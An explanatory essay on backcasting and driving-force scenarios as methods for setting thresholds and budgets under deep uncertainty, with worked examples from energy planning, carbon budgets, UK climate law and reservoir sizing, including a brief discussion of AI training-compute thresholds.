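# Backcasting and driving-force scenarios as ways to set thresholds and budgets under deep uncertainty

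## What are the two methods, and when is uncertainty deep?

Backcasting and driving-force scenarios are two methods of long-range planning. Both developed in the second half of the twentieth century, and planners have used them most for energy, water, transport and climate. In backcasting, planners choose a future outcome and work back to the steps and limits it requires today. Driving-force scenarios, which much of the literature calls "exploratory scenarios", are several plausible accounts of the future that planners build from the forces that shape a system, such as population, prices, technology and politics. Either method can produce a number for a plan or a law, such as a cap on emissions, the size of a reservoir, or the amount of computation above which an AI developer must report to a regulator.

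One planning problem will show the difference. In *Back to the Future*, Damsø, Christensen and Kjær (2014) supposed that by 2050 the Danish Region of Zealand, 17 municipalities in the east of the country, would run entirely on its own renewable energy. To work out what must be true now for this to happen, they projected that demand would grow from 96 petajoules (PJ) in 2008 to 187 PJ by 2050 if nobody intervened, and estimated that local renewable resources could yield 129 PJ. The region therefore has to cut projected demand by at least 58 PJ, and rather more in practice, because some energy is lost in turning biomass or wind into usable energy. They estimated that efficiency measures could bring demand down to 75 PJ, which makes the outcome feasible in principle.

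A planner in the same region could also ask how different forces might change it. She would list what could affect energy demand and supply over forty years, such as the oil price, farm yields, electric cars and Copenhagen's demand for power, and write a few very different futures based on them. Then she would look for a grid that could cope with all of these futures. This would tell her how much capacity to build without her having to say which future she prefers.

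### Origins

Planning from a goal predates the term "backcasting". *Consolidating backcasting* (Kishita, Höjer and Quist, 2024) traces the method to the "normative forecasting" of the late 1960s, in which engineers set a technological goal and asked what development it would require. The Apollo programme is the standard example.

Backcasting became a method of policy analysis during a debate over American energy policy. In 1976 the United States used about 75 quads (quadrillion British thermal units) of primary energy a year, and most official projections for 2000 were between 130 and 170. *Energy Strategy* (Lovins, 1976) compared two paths over the next 50 years. The official path extended recent growth and needed 450 to 800 nuclear reactors by 2000. Amory Lovins, a physicist who represented Friends of the Earth in Britain, opposed it and proposed a "soft" path that ended in 2025 with an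 economy run almost wholly on renewable sources. He then worked out what had to happen first: Americans would double the efficiency with which they used energy, demand would be about 95 quads in 2000 and lower thereafter, and coal use would expand modestly and temporarily to cover the transition. He called the proportions illustrative.

Lovins argued for working backwards because planners who add one power station at a time never see the other path, and each station they build makes that path harder to reach by committing money, skills and infrastructure elsewhere. This is a good argument against extrapolation, which the federal agencies and the oil companies were using. It is weaker against driving-force scenarios, which are also meant to avoid extending a single trend.

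Lovins called the method "backward-looking analysis". John Robinson, working in Canada, gave it its present name in *Energy backcasting* (1982), and in *Futures under glass* (1990) he proposed it for any area of human activity over horizons of 20 to 100 years. Damsø and colleagues list Robinson's six steps: determine the objectives; specify goals, constraints and targets; describe the present system; specify the exogenous variables, which the planner does not control; carry out the scenario analysis; and analyse the impacts. The fourth step requires the planner to assume something about population or prices, so a backcast usually contains a forecast. In Zealand's backcast, the 187 PJ is a projection, and if demand were heading for 150 PJ instead, the required cut would fall from 58 PJ to 21 PJ.

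Kishita and colleagues recount that from the early 1990s researchers in the Netherlands, Sweden and Canada involved citizens and firms in backcasting, partly to win their commitment and partly because an outcome chosen by an analyst alone has little legitimacy.

Most accounts of scenario planning start with the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked with the American defence establishment in the 1940s and 1950s. The oil company Shell later became the model for business use. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, repeat the famous story that Shell reacted more nimbly than it otherwise would have when oil prices collapsed in the early 1980s, because its managers had already thought through such a fall. Practitioners usually write three or four scenarios, built around the forces that matter most and are least certain. Some participants may find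 a scenario very unlikely, but nobody should be able to prove it impossible.

### Three questions about the future

*Scenario types and techniques* (Börjeson et al., 2006) sorts studies of the future by what the user wants to know. Predictive scenarios address what will happen, exploratory scenarios what can happen, and normative scenarios how to reach a specific target. Driving-force scenarios are exploratory and backcasts are normative. *An uncertain future, deep uncertainty, scenarios, robustness and adaptation* (Maier, Guillaume et al., 2016) adds that predictive and exploratory work runs forward from the present, while normative work usually runs backward from the target.

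The typology distinguishes exploratory scenarios from low, medium and high projections, which are often confused with them. An agency that publishes such projections has made one forecast with a margin around it, since all three normally rest on the same account of how the system works. Exploratory scenarios differ in their assumptions about the system itself.

Forecasts, backcasts and driving-force scenarios also fail in different ways. A forecast is wrong if the predicted future does not arrive. Backcasters do not claim that their chosen outcome is likely, so the error to look for is a set of steps that would not have led to it even if everyone had taken them. A set of driving-force scenarios fails if events fall outside all of them, or if a plan that coped with every scenario still fails in practice.

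Backcasting differs from simple deadline planning, although both work backward from a goal. A couple who marry on 14 June and know that the printer needs three weeks can count back to the day they must send off the invitations. Their plan requires no structural change. In Höjer's version of backcasting, as described by Kishita and colleagues, the analyst sets the goal and then checks whether it seems reachable without such change. If it does, ordinary planning is enough. Zealand needed more than ordinary planning because projected demand exceeded the local resource by nearly half. In Börjeson and colleagues' terms, the wedding is a "preserving" case and Zealand a "transforming" one, and backcasting is for transforming cases.

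Real studies mix the types, so it helps to treat the presence of norms and the direction of reasoning as separate features of a scenario, as Van Notten and colleagues (2003) do. The Global Scenarios Group, which the Stockholm Environment Institute convened in 1995, wrote stories of conventional growth, collapse and a "Great Transition", much as exploratory scenario writers do, and then used them to argue for a change in society's values. Backcasters sometimes start from a future they want to avoid.

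### Targets, thresholds and budgets

A target is an outcome that somebody wants to reach by a certain date, as when a household means to have 5,000 euros saved by December. A threshold is a value whose crossing triggers a duty, a test or an action: a nursery sends a child home at a temperature of 38°C. A budget is an amount that people may use, or must provide, over a stated period. A phone plan with 20 gigabytes of data a month is a budget, and so, on the must-provide side, are the 50 hours of practice that a learner driver has to log within a year. (A carbon budget has the same form, with emissions in the place of gigabytes.)

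Thresholds and budgets fail in different ways. The nursery applies its threshold to each child separately, so a badly chosen one sends home the wrong children. A budget covers everyone's combined use, so a badly chosen one runs out early or leaves much of it unspent, even though no single user did anything unusual.

Two further terms connect these numbers to outcomes. A guardrail is an outcome that planners declare unacceptable and from which they calculate the permitted paths. A response function is the relation that converts the quantity under control into the outcome that matters. Take a road with a pedestrian crossing that drivers first see from 28 metres away. The guardrail is a car that cannot stop in time. For a driver who takes one second to react and whose brakes slow the car by 7 metres per second every second, the response function from speed *v* (in metres per second) to stopping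 distance *d* (in metres) is

*d* = *v* + *v*²/14.

Setting *d* to 28 gives a speed of 14 metres per second, or about 50 kilometres an hour, which the town posts as the limit. On ice, the brakes may work only a fifth as well. Stopping from the same speed then takes 84 metres, so a driver who obeys the sign hits the pedestrian. The limit no longer protects anybody because the town calculated it from a response function that has changed.

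### When uncertainty is deep

Some planners, such as motor insurers, do not know what will happen but have probabilities that everyone accepts. For them, standard decision analysis has a clear rule: list the possible futures, value each option's result in each future, weight those values by probability, and choose the option with the best average.

Suppose a town must choose between a small reservoir for 40 million euros and a large one for 80 million, and that in a dry future the small one would bring shortages costing another 100 million. If *p* is the probability of the dry future, the small reservoir has an expected cost of 40 + 100*p* million, and the large one costs 80 million either way. The small one has the lower expected cost if *p* is below 0.4. If the town's hydrologists agree that *p* is 0.2, the town can settle on the small reservoir.

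Now suppose one hydrologist says 0.2, another says 0.6, and no rainfall record is long enough to settle it. Lempert and colleagues call uncertainty deep when the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, at least one of three things: the model of the system, the probabilities, or the value of the outcomes. The hydrologists disagree about the probabilities. The town would face a dispute about the model if engineers disagreed on whether higher prices reduce water use, and one about value if some residents counted a dry riverbed as a loss and others did not.

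The town can compare regrets without agreeing on *p*. Regret is how much worse a choice turns out than the best choice for the future that occurs. In the dry future, the small reservoir costs 140 million and the large one costs 80 million, so choosing the small one has a regret of 60 million. In the wet future, choosing the large one has a regret of 40 million. A town that wants to keep its worst regret as low as possible therefore builds the large one. This method doesn't need probabilities, but it still needs a model that gives the possible futures and the cost of each choice in them.

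Lempert and colleagues accept that decision analysis is the only logically consistent basis for choosing where its assumptions hold. This concedes much of the Bayesian argument that anyone can name a subjective probability and ought to act on it. But they doubt that the assumptions hold over several decades, for two reasons. Experts consistently underestimate how likely they are to be surprised, and when a decision has many parties, each tends to choose the probabilities that support the policy it already wanted. The second reason seems stronger for public thresholds and budgets, because a legislature whose members hold contrary hunches has no single estimate to act on, as the owner of a firm does.

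Uncertainty is seldom deep in every part of a problem, so planners do better to assess it separately for each variable. On climate change, the same authors suggest, scientists might well agree on a probability distribution for how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases, but nobody can supply one for the chance that new technology will make cutting emissions much cheaper. Maier and colleagues likewise find that most analyses need best available knowledge for some parts, probabilities for others and a set of distinct futures for the rest.

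The three kinds of disagreement also affect the two methods differently. People who cannot agree on the value of outcomes will struggle to start a backcast, because they have to choose an outcome first, but they can still write driving-force scenarios together. Disagreement about how likely a future is matters less in backcasting, while ignorance of the model weakens both methods.

### Unstable trends

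A number derived from a trend is only as reliable as the trend, and trends fail in three ways. Lovins's article contains an example of each.

Growth rates may change, and even a small change can greatly affect how much investment is needed. Planners in 1976 assumed that American electricity use would grow by 6.5 percent a year until 1985. Lovins noted that if it grew by 5.5 percent instead, the country could save about 18 percent of its energy programme's total investment of more than a trillion dollars.

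A relationship that forecasters rely on may also stop holding. Official policy assumed that growth in energy use was closely and causally linked to economic growth, so a forecast of the economy could be used to predict energy demand. Lovins argued that insulation, better engines and the reuse of waste heat would let the economy grow for decades on roughly constant energy. If he was right, the forecasters' response function was wrong, and even an accurate economic forecast would have led to a wrong forecast of demand.

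Finally, the measure may stop tracking what it is meant to measure. In Britain primary energy, the fuel that goes into the system, had doubled since 1900, while the energy that reached cars, furnaces and machines had risen by only half. The rest of the growth had gone into running the fuel industries. Using primary energy to gauge useful energy would have made the improvement look about twice as large as it was.

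Planners who expect any of this can attach signposts and triggers to a plan. A signpost is an indicator they watch, and a trigger is the value at which they change the plan. The town with the small reservoir might track the five-year average flow of its river and commit in advance to starting a second dam if the flow drops below a stated level.

The regulation of artificial intelligence relies on an unstable trend in how much capability developers get from computation. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to adjust a model's internal values during training. Its unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which measures the number of operations, not their speed. More training compute has generally produced more capable models, which makes it an attractive quantity to regulate. Algorithmic efficiency is the capability that a unit of compute yields,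 and it rises as researchers find better methods. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. If, for illustration, efficiency doubled every year, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP three years after the base year would have an effective compute of 8 × 10²⁵. A threshold in plain FLOP ignores this eightfold gain. Some proposals therefore use a relative threshold, which regulators set in relation to the current largest system, for instance at a tenth of its training compute, so that the threshold rises whenever somebody trains a larger model.

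## How does working back from an outcome produce a number?

Robinson's six steps come down to four when the goal is to get a number. Planners choose an outcome, fix the conditions it needs, work backward to derive milestones, and test whether the plan is feasible. Most of the numbers come from the second and third steps. If the plan is not feasible, they have to change a condition or give up the outcome.

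### The steps in the Tyndall scenarios

Between 2000 and 2005, researchers at the Tyndall Centre, a British climate research institute, worked out how the United Kingdom could cut its carbon dioxide (CO₂) emissions by 60 percent by 2050. *The Tyndall decarbonisation scenarios—Part I* (Mander, Bows and colleagues, 2008) describes their method.

They took the outcome from government policy. The Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution had proposed the 60 percent cut in 2000, as Britain's fair share of a worldwide effort to hold the concentration of CO₂ at about 550 parts per million (ppm). The team started from emissions of 165 million tonnes of carbon (MtC) in 2002, which left about 65 MtC for 2050. (Official policy measured the cut from 1990. One tonne of carbon makes 3.67 tonnes of CO₂.)

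A country with cleaner fuels can use more energy for the same 65 MtC, so the team set conditions for four levels of consumption in 2050, from 90 to 330 million tonnes of oil equivalent (Mtoe). Actual consumption was about 170 Mtoe. They divided demand among 15 sectors, such as households, road freight and international aviation, and gave each an average yearly change, which a spreadsheet compounded over the 48 years from 2002. Then they matched fuels to the demand and multiplied the amount of each fuel by its carbon content. If the total missed the 65 MtC, they adjusted the fuel mix and recalculated.

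The table sets out the four end-points. The two middle columns follow by arithmetic from the 170 Mtoe, 165 MtC and 65 MtC above.

| Energy use in 2050 | Average yearly change in energy use | Cut needed in carbon per unit of energy | Changes for which the workshop worked out a path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 Mtoe | −1.3% | 26% | More public transport, thriftier buildings, hydrogen, carbon capture |
| 130 Mtoe | −0.6% | 48% | Hydrogen from coal for transport, energy service companies, changes to buildings |
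| 200 Mtoe | +0.3% | 67% | Nuclear power, biofuels, railways, more runways |
| 330 Mtoe | +1.4% | 80% | Nuclear power on a large scale, new supply networks |

All four end-points meet the same target. (Planners can also keep one end-point and repeat the backcast in several external scenarios.)

To derive the milestones, the team invited twenty people, most of them from organisations that deliver energy policy. For each end-point, the participants listed "critical factors" for 2030 and 2015, meaning how far technology, behaviour or infrastructure had to have changed by each date. They broke the most important factors down into specific changes, and only then proposed policies to bring those changes about. In the 330 Mtoe future, for example, a country running largely on nuclear power in 2050 needs reactor sites long before then, and siting and licensing rules before that.

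The intermediate dates also helped account for total emissions, which matter because the climate responds to everything emitted along the way. A country that made all its cuts in the late 2040s could reach 65 MtC in 2050 and still have caused most of the climate damage it would have caused by then without cuts.

The team tested feasibility in several ways. They kept the yearly changes in each sector within bounds suggested by British history since 1970. They asked twenty experts whether eight draft end-points were credible, and took four forward. At the final workshop, academics and other invited participants scored the finished scenarios on twelve criteria. The scores were not added up, because the aim was to show consequences rather than pick a winner. The team had little money, so it wrote the draft end-points itself, along with the paths for the less important factors. These tests were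 soft, and the exercise established only that a few dozen informed people in the early 2000s found these futures believable.

Its most useful finding about the number was that the 60 percent target left out international aviation and shipping. The Royal Commission had excluded them because they belonged to no country's emissions inventory. One government estimate put Britain's international aviation alone at 14 to 21 MtC by 2050. If that has to fit inside the 65 MtC, 44 to 51 MtC is left for the rest of the economy. The target was therefore too loose for its 550 ppm goal, and more care in the later steps could not have corrected this.

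### Guardrails and corridors

The Tyndall team looked for acceptable futures by trial and error. Petschel-Held, Schellnhuber and colleagues formulated the search mathematically in *The Tolerable Windows Approach* (1999). Planners state their guardrails, model the system, and calculate every path that stays within the guardrails. The German Advisory Council on Global Change had used an early version in 1995, for the first conference of the parties to the UN climate convention.

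The Council's guardrails were a ceiling on global temperature and a limit on how fast it may rise. To set the ceiling, the Council took the warmest global average of the last interglacial period, 16.1°C, and added a tolerance of 0.5°C. The result, 16.6°C, is 2°C above the pre-industrial level of 14.6°C. The limit on the rate of warming was 0.2°C per decade, falling to zero over the last degree below the ceiling.

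The model has two main equations:

yearly change in *C* = *BF* + *βE* − *σ*(*C* − 290)

yearly change in *T* = *μ* ln(*C*/290) − *α*(*T* − 14.6)

Here *C* is the concentration of CO₂ in ppm, which was 290 before industrialization, and *T* is the global temperature. *E* is a year's emissions and *F* is all emissions to date, both in billions of tonnes of carbon (GtC). The other letters are constants. Emissions raise the concentration, the ocean absorbs some of the added CO₂, and a higher concentration warms the surface until the Earth loses heat as fast as it gains it.

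The equations turn emissions into a temperature when run forward. To run them backward, suppose that the temperature has settled at the ceiling and nothing is changing. The second equation then gives ln(*C*/290) = (*α*/*μ*) × 2. With the constants that Petschel-Held and colleagues used, *α*/*μ* is 0.195, so *C* is 429 ppm. With emissions at zero, the first equation gives *F* = (*σ*/*B*) × (429 − 290), and since *σ*/*B* is 14.2, *F* is about 1,975 GtC. Humanity had emitted 426 GtC by 1995, which left about 1,550 GtC to emit.

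The speed limit affects when that total can be emitted. Under both guardrails, at most 475 GtC of the 1,550 could be emitted by 2050, and about 45 percent of the total had to wait until after 2200. Even emitting 475 GtC by 2050 required an absurd path on which the world emitted 125 GtC at once, about sixteen times its annual emissions. The authors kept this result in the paper because it showed that the guardrails were incomplete, and then added a limit of 2 percent a year on how fast emissions could change.

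They then calculated which emissions paths would stay within this limit. Emissions could keep growing as usual for at most about 15 years, and would then have to fall by 2 percent a year for a very long time. If the world began to change course at once, the transition could take up to 30 years. The smallest sustained cut that would meet the limit was 0.7 percent a year, starting immediately. The authors warned that all these figures were provisional because the model was very simple.

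The outcome of such a calculation is usually drawn as a corridor, a band that shows the lowest and highest emissions possible in each year. The corridor is easy to misread because a path can stay inside it every year and still exceed the total budget. For example, a student who has 1,200 euros for three months and needs at least 200 a month can spend up to 800 in any one month, but only if she spends 200 in each of the other two. Her corridor therefore runs from 200 to 800 in every month, but spending 800 in all three would take 2,400 euros.

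The emissions corridor works in the same way. Its upper edge in 2200 is 6.1 GtC, which the world can reach only by cutting emissions by 2 percent a year until 2105 and then letting them grow again. A path that stays high throughout may lie inside the corridor every year and still break a guardrail, so planners have to run the whole path through the model to check it.

The method does not recommend any one path within the corridor. IPCC's *Inverse modelling and guardrail analysis*, part of an assessment by the UN's climate science panel, contrasts it with cost-benefit analysis, which singles out one path. To choose a path within the corridor, planners need a further criterion, such as cost or fairness. They can also leave the choice open and adjust as they go, which is an advantage under deep uncertainty but inconvenient for a legislature that has to set a single figure.

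The corridor can also be empty. A backcast is most informative when this happens, because it shows which goals cannot be met together. When Petschel-Held and colleagues lowered the limit on warming from 0.2 to 0.1°C per decade and still allowed emissions to fall by no more than 2 percent a year, no emissions path remained, which left a choice between faster warming and steeper cuts. The IPCC reports a similar finding from Toth and colleagues (2002) that if emissions grew as usual until 2040, no later effort, however expensive, could keep the worldwide transformation of ecosystems to 30 percent or less.

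### The objection that the outcome is a value judgement

The result of the calculation depends on the guardrails, which are value judgements. For example, the Council's members based their speed limit on the reasoning that warming of 0.2°C per decade might cost 4 to 5 percent of national income, which they thought was about the most a society could bear. They supported this with West Germany's annual transfers to the East at the time, which had strained the country's finances. Another council could have chosen 2 or 8 percent and derived a different corridor with equally good mathematics.

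Petschel-Held and colleagues accept that setting the guardrails is ultimately not a task for science, and they expect different decision-makers to set different ones. They argue that the method keeps this judgement visible and separate from the physics, so people can dispute one without disputing the other. Cost-benefit analysis needs even more value judgements. Somebody has to put a price on human life and decide how much future generations count before the analyst can calculate a best path. Negotiators rarely agree on such values, but they have often agreed on limits, as in the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer.

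I think this is a good reply for public decisions, where people who weigh things differently may still agree on what they will not accept. But a guardrail treats 1.99°C as tolerable and 2.01°C as forbidden, which makes sense only if damage rises very steeply at that point. The authors concede that nobody can reliably locate such points in the climate system. They suggest making the limit gradual, or stating a guardrail as a level of risk, as Dutch law does when it entitles citizens to protection against a once-in-a-hundred-years flood.

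### The remaining carbon budget

When the only guardrail is a temperature, the backward calculation shrinks to one line, because the warming that CO₂ causes is almost proportional to the total amount ever emitted. Forster, Walsh and colleagues (2026), in *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*, use this to estimate the remaining carbon budget, the amount of CO₂ that the world can still emit before it reaches a given level of warming:

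budget = (limit − warming so far − expected non-CO₂ warming − later warming after net zero) ÷ warming per tonne − correction for feedbacks

Net zero is when people remove as much CO₂ from the air as they emit. The non-CO₂ term covers methane and other gases, and also the cooling lost as the air gets cleaner, because some pollution reflects sunlight. The feedbacks are processes such as thawing permafrost, which releases carbon.

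Human-induced warming averaged 1.24°C over 2016–2025, and gases and particles other than CO₂ will probably add 0.10°C. The central estimate deducts nothing for warming after net zero, so a 1.5°C limit leaves 0.16°C for further CO₂ emissions. At 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes (Gt) of CO₂, this allows about 356 Gt. That budget starts in the middle of the decade because 1.24°C is a ten-year average, and the world emitted 213 Gt between then and the end of 2025. Subtracting those emissions and another 7 Gt for feedbacks leaves about 136 Gt with these rounded inputs. The published figure is 130 Gt from the start of 2026, for a 50 percent chance of staying within 1.5°C.

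The budget is the difference between two large numbers, so small revisions to either change it a lot. If scientists revise their estimate of past warming by 0.01°C, the budget changes by 0.01 ÷ 0.45 × 1,000, or about 22 Gt, which is half a year of global emissions. A change of less than 1 percent in the warming estimate changes the budget by about 17 percent.

In June 2026, the remaining carbon budget was estimated at 130 Gt, the same as the year before, even though the world had emitted about 42 Gt in 2025. According to Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* (2026), human-induced warming had risen less than expected in the latest assessment, which largely offset the year's emissions. By the formula, a difference of about 0.02°C is enough to offset them.

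Revisions have more often lowered the budget. Forster and colleagues put it about 370 Gt below the IPCC's figure for the start of 2020. Emissions since then account for about 250 Gt of the fall, and most of the rest comes from a new estimate of how much warming cleaner air will unmask.

The budget depends on the chosen odds as well as the physics. For an 83 percent chance of staying within 1.5°C, the budget from the start of 2026 was 30 Gt, or less than nine months of emissions at the 2025 rate. These odds reflect only uncertainty about the warming per tonne. Working backward, 30 Gt corresponds to about 0.64°C of warming per 1,000 Gt, instead of 0.45°C. Whether to plan for the middle estimate or the cautious one is another value judgement, and it changes the budget by 100 Gt.

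The odds do not cover every uncertainty. The 130 Gt budget depends on the world roughly halving its methane emissions between 2020 and 2050, and Forster and colleagues estimate that success or failure in cutting non-CO₂ gases could raise or lower the budget by around 200 Gt, which is more than the whole budget. Even so, climate planners have the advantage of a response function that can be expressed as one number. A regulator who wanted to derive an AI compute threshold from an unacceptable harm would need a comparable figure for harm per unit of compute.

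### Several boundaries, and the objection about carbon removal

People may want to limit more than warming. Bossy, Ciais and colleagues (2025), in *Spaces of anthropogenic CO2 emissions compatible with climate boundaries*, ran an inverse calculation with four guardrails: warming stays below 2°C, the sea rises by less than 5 cm per decade, the ocean's pH falls by no more than 0.2, and the Arctic keeps its summer ice. They generated a large set of random futures for temperature and CO₂ concentration up to the year 2500, all below 2°C, and worked back to the emissions that would produce each one. Because the physics is uncertain, they repeated this with 1,500 versions of their climate model.

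The reported "safety level" is the share of the 1,500 versions in which at least one path stays within the boundaries. This measure is generous because the path that works may differ from one version to the next, and nobody knows in advance which version is true. A safety level of 80 percent therefore does not mean that any particular plan has an 80 percent chance of success.

If emissions peak in 2030, the world reaches net zero after 2050, and it can eventually remove up to 10 GtC a year from the air, the safety level is 80 percent for the 2°C boundary alone and 35 percent for all four boundaries together. Sea ice causes most of the drop, since the safety level for that boundary alone is only 37 percent. If the world reaches net zero before 2050, the levels rise to 90 percent for the 2°C boundary and 55 percent for all four.

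A carbon budget sets total emissions but not their timing, and the study shows that sea level depends on timing too. For a 67 percent safety level on sea-level rise, emissions that peak in 2025 must reach net zero by 2079. If they peak six years later, in 2031, the deadline comes 24 years earlier, in 2055.

All of these results depend on carbon removal. Ten GtC is about 37 Gt of CO₂, nearly as much as the world now emits each year from fossil fuels and industry, and no one has removed CO₂ on close to this scale. This is a general weakness of backcasting, because planners who have fixed the outcome can nearly always make it look achievable by assuming more of a technology that barely exists. The number they derive for today will then be too generous.

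One reply is that a backcast makes this dependence easy to measure, since planners can take out the doubtful technology and calculate again. When Bossy and colleagues took out removal, the safety level fell from 80 to 11 percent for 2°C and from 35 to 4 percent for all four boundaries, even if emissions had peaked in 2025. Planners can also restrict themselves to proven technologies from the start. The Tyndall team tried to do this by admitting only technologies that were established or "on the horizon", but the second category included carbon capture and hydrogen from nuclear heat.

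The reply is sound, but it does not remove the risk, because removal would come long after the emissions. In the same study, if emissions peak before 2030, the world can keep to 2°C, at a safety level of 67 percent, without removing much CO₂ before 2060. People would therefore use the larger budget decades before they found out whether removal works, and they could not take the emissions back. The study may also understate the need for removal, since it assumes that the world first cuts emissions as far as the most ambitious published scenarios do. A cautious planner would set today's number assuming little or no use of the unproven technology, and relax the number later if the technology succeeds.

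### A carbon budget in law

The United Kingdom has written this kind of reasoning into law. Under the Climate Change Act 2008, Parliament sets a limit on net greenhouse gas emissions for every five-year period, twelve years before the period begins. The government proposes each limit after advice from the independent Climate Change Committee. The same Act sets the outcome, which since 2019 has been net zero by 2050.

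The UK's Seventh Carbon Budget covers 2038 to 2042. To set its level, the Climate Change Committee modelled each sector of the economy, such as surface transport and housing, and assembled a "Balanced Pathway" to net zero by 2050. CO2RE's *The Seventh Carbon Budget* explains that the level of the budget is the sum of emissions along this pathway during the budget period. The Committee's own *The Seventh Carbon Budget* (2025) gives the total for those five years as 535 million tonnes of CO₂ equivalent (MtCO₂e), a unit that converts all greenhouse gases into the amount of CO₂ with the same warming effect. This is an average of 107 million tonnes a year, 87 percent below the 1990 level. The Committee did not calculate the budget as a British share of the 130 Gt that remain for the world.

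Many pathways lead to net zero in 2050, and they would give different totals for 2038–42. The Committee had offered several in earlier advice, but only one this time. In the House of Commons' *Committee oral evidence* (2026), members of Parliament asked why. The Committee's chair, Nigel Topping, answered that each new budget leaves five years less to plan for, and that many of the key actions now rely on technologies with little uncertainty. In effect, he was saying that the range of plausible pathways had narrowed. That may be right for electric cars, but it is a forecast, and the 535 figure depends on it.

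Changing the outcome can also change the number. *Carbon Budgets*, the British government's guidance page, lists a limit of 1,725 MtCO₂e for the fifth budget (2028–32) and 965 MtCO₂e for the sixth (2033–37), the first on the way to net zero. The limit tightened by more than the difference between these figures, because the sixth budget is also the first to include Britain's share of international aviation and shipping. Regulations debated in the House of Lords in June 2026 (Hansard's *Climate Change Act 2008 (International Aviation and International Shipping) Regulations 2026*) formalised this inclusion, 18 years after the Tyndall team had criticised the omission.

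Britain met its first three budgets by margins of 1, 14 and 15 percent. The limits were therefore achievable, but meeting them does not show that they were well chosen, since a country can also meet a budget that is too loose.

The Seventh Carbon Budget came into force on 26 June 2026, according to UK Parliament's *Carbon Budget Order 2026* (2026). Miliband (2026), the energy secretary, had laid the draft order on 2 June to set the next interim target towards net zero. The House of Lords approved it on 23 June and the Commons approved it the next day by 238 votes to 94, as CIBSE Journal's *MPs approve new target to cut carbon by 87% by 2042* reports.

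The Lords also passed, by 61 votes to 60, an amendment expressing regret over the order without blocking it. Its supporters objected mainly to the measures they expected, including more intermittent renewables, a carbon tax and fewer livestock. The order sets the 535 figure but prescribes none of these measures, leaving the government to publish a plan for meeting it.

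## How does working forward from driving forces produce a number?

Planners who work forward from driving forces get several figures, one for each future they describe, and still have to decide which to use. The Climate Change Committee, by contrast, could give Parliament a single figure because the law had already fixed the outcome.

### The Shell procedure

The best-known way of writing such scenarios comes from Shell. Pierre Wack, who led the company's scenario work in the early 1970s, described it in two 1985 articles in the *Harvard Business Review*. Two later heads of scenario planning at Shell wrote handbooks. Peter Schwartz's *The Art of the Long View* (1991) sets out the method in steps, and Kees van der Heijden's *Scenarios* (1996) explains how a firm can make the method part of its ordinary planning.

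Planners start with the decision they have to make, because a driving force matters only if it could change that decision. Take the town whose two hydrologists disagree about rainfall. Suppose it uses 10 million cubic metres of water a year and has to decide how much storage it will need by 2050. Its planners list whatever might affect the answer, such as population, local industry, rainfall, the price of water, leaking pipes and gardeners' habits.

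They then separate what is predetermined from what is uncertain. Wack called an element predetermined if the events behind it had already happened, or almost certainly would, but their consequences had not yet arrived. After heavy rain on the upper Ganges, for example, one can be confident that the flood will reach the towns downstream some days later. For oil, his team looked at how much each exporting country had left in the ground and how much more income it could usefully spend. No big exporter had plenty of both. The countries with the largest reserves therefore had little reason to keep raising output to suit their customers, and the team came to regard a sharp price rise as close to certain, though its date was not. Predetermined elements belong in every scenario. The town's 1960s pipes, for example, will wear out whatever else happens.

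The planners rank the remaining forces by how uncertain each one is and how much it would affect the decision. Gardeners' habits, for example, are hard to predict but make little difference to a reservoir. The two forces that rank highest on both counts become the axes of a grid. Here the axes are whether the river shrinks as the climate dries and whether the town grows. Each of the grid's four quadrants gets a scenario. The axes should be independent. If dry summers would drive people out of the town, the quadrant with a shrinking river and a growing population makes no sense.

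Next, the planners write a storyline for each quadrant, with causes and rough dates. In one, a food factory opens in 2031, two housing estates follow, and the river fails in the summer of 2038. The planners can then check whether the events could plausibly lead to one another. They also use the storyline to set the forces that are not on the axes, since a town with a new factory and a failing river will probably charge more for water and mend its pipes sooner.

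The figures come last. Suppose that by 2050 the town needs 14 million cubic metres of water a year if it grows and 9 million if it does not, and that in a bad year the river supplies 9 million, or 6 million if the climate has dried. In each scenario, the storage the town needs is its demand minus the river's supply.

| | River supplies 9 million | River supplies 6 million |
|---|---|---|
| Town needs 14 million | 5 million | 8 million |
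| Town needs 9 million | 0 | 3 million |

Wack saw little value in scenarios that start with figures, such as a high and a low oil price. Managers already know the price may be high or low, and such scenarios do not help them understand what would change it.

### From four stories to one number

The town now has four answers, 0, 3, 5 and 8 million cubic metres, but can build only one reservoir. The procedure gives no rule for choosing among them. In Schwartz's remaining steps, planners try out a decision in each scenario and pick signposts, but both steps require a candidate decision first.

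Planners commonly take the central case. A grid of four scenarios has no centre, so the town would have to average the four answers, which gives 4 million. That is too little in both futures with growth and more than the town needs in the other two. Even when a set has a middle scenario, planners who use it are assuming that it is more likely than the rest, or that building too much and building too little do about equal harm.

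The town could instead plan for the worst case and build for 8 million. This makes sense if running short is far worse than paying for an idle reservoir, and if nothing worse than the fourth scenario can happen. It also assumes that people agree on which future is worst, and the treasurer might well pick the one in which the town needs no storage but still has to repay the loan.

Taking a percentile means choosing a number that will be enough in, for example, nine futures out of ten. This requires probabilities, and the town's hydrologists disagree about the chance of a dry future, with estimates of 20 and 60 percent. Suppose that growth has a 50 percent chance and is independent of rainfall. On the lower estimate, there is a 10 percent chance that the town will need 8 million, so a reservoir of 5 million is enough nine times in ten. On the higher estimate, that chance is 30 percent, and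 the town has to build for 8 million. The size of the reservoir therefore depends on which estimate the town uses, even though the percentile looks like the most exact of the routes.

The last route is to look for a number that is tolerable in every scenario. Suppose a neighbouring town can sell up to 3 million cubic metres in a bad year, and ratepayers will put up with as much as 6 million of unused storage. The reservoir must then hold at least 5 million, to get through the driest and busiest future, and at most 6 million, to be bearable in the one where nobody needs it. Anything between 5 and 6 million will do, and nobody has had to name a probability. But if the neighbour could sell only 1 million, the minimum would be 7 million and no size would work. People also have to agree on what they can tolerate, which is the same kind of judgement as setting a guardrail. (Choosing by regret gives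 a best compromise even when no number is tolerable everywhere.)

### Four cases for data-centre electricity

In April 2025 the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy policy, published four cases for the future electricity use of data centres, the buildings that house the servers for AI and other digital services. Data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billions of kilowatt-hours) in 2024, around 1.5 percent of the world's electricity. According to the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*, a data centre can be running in two to three years, while power stations and grids take longer. Grid planners therefore have to choose a figure for demand before they know what it will be.

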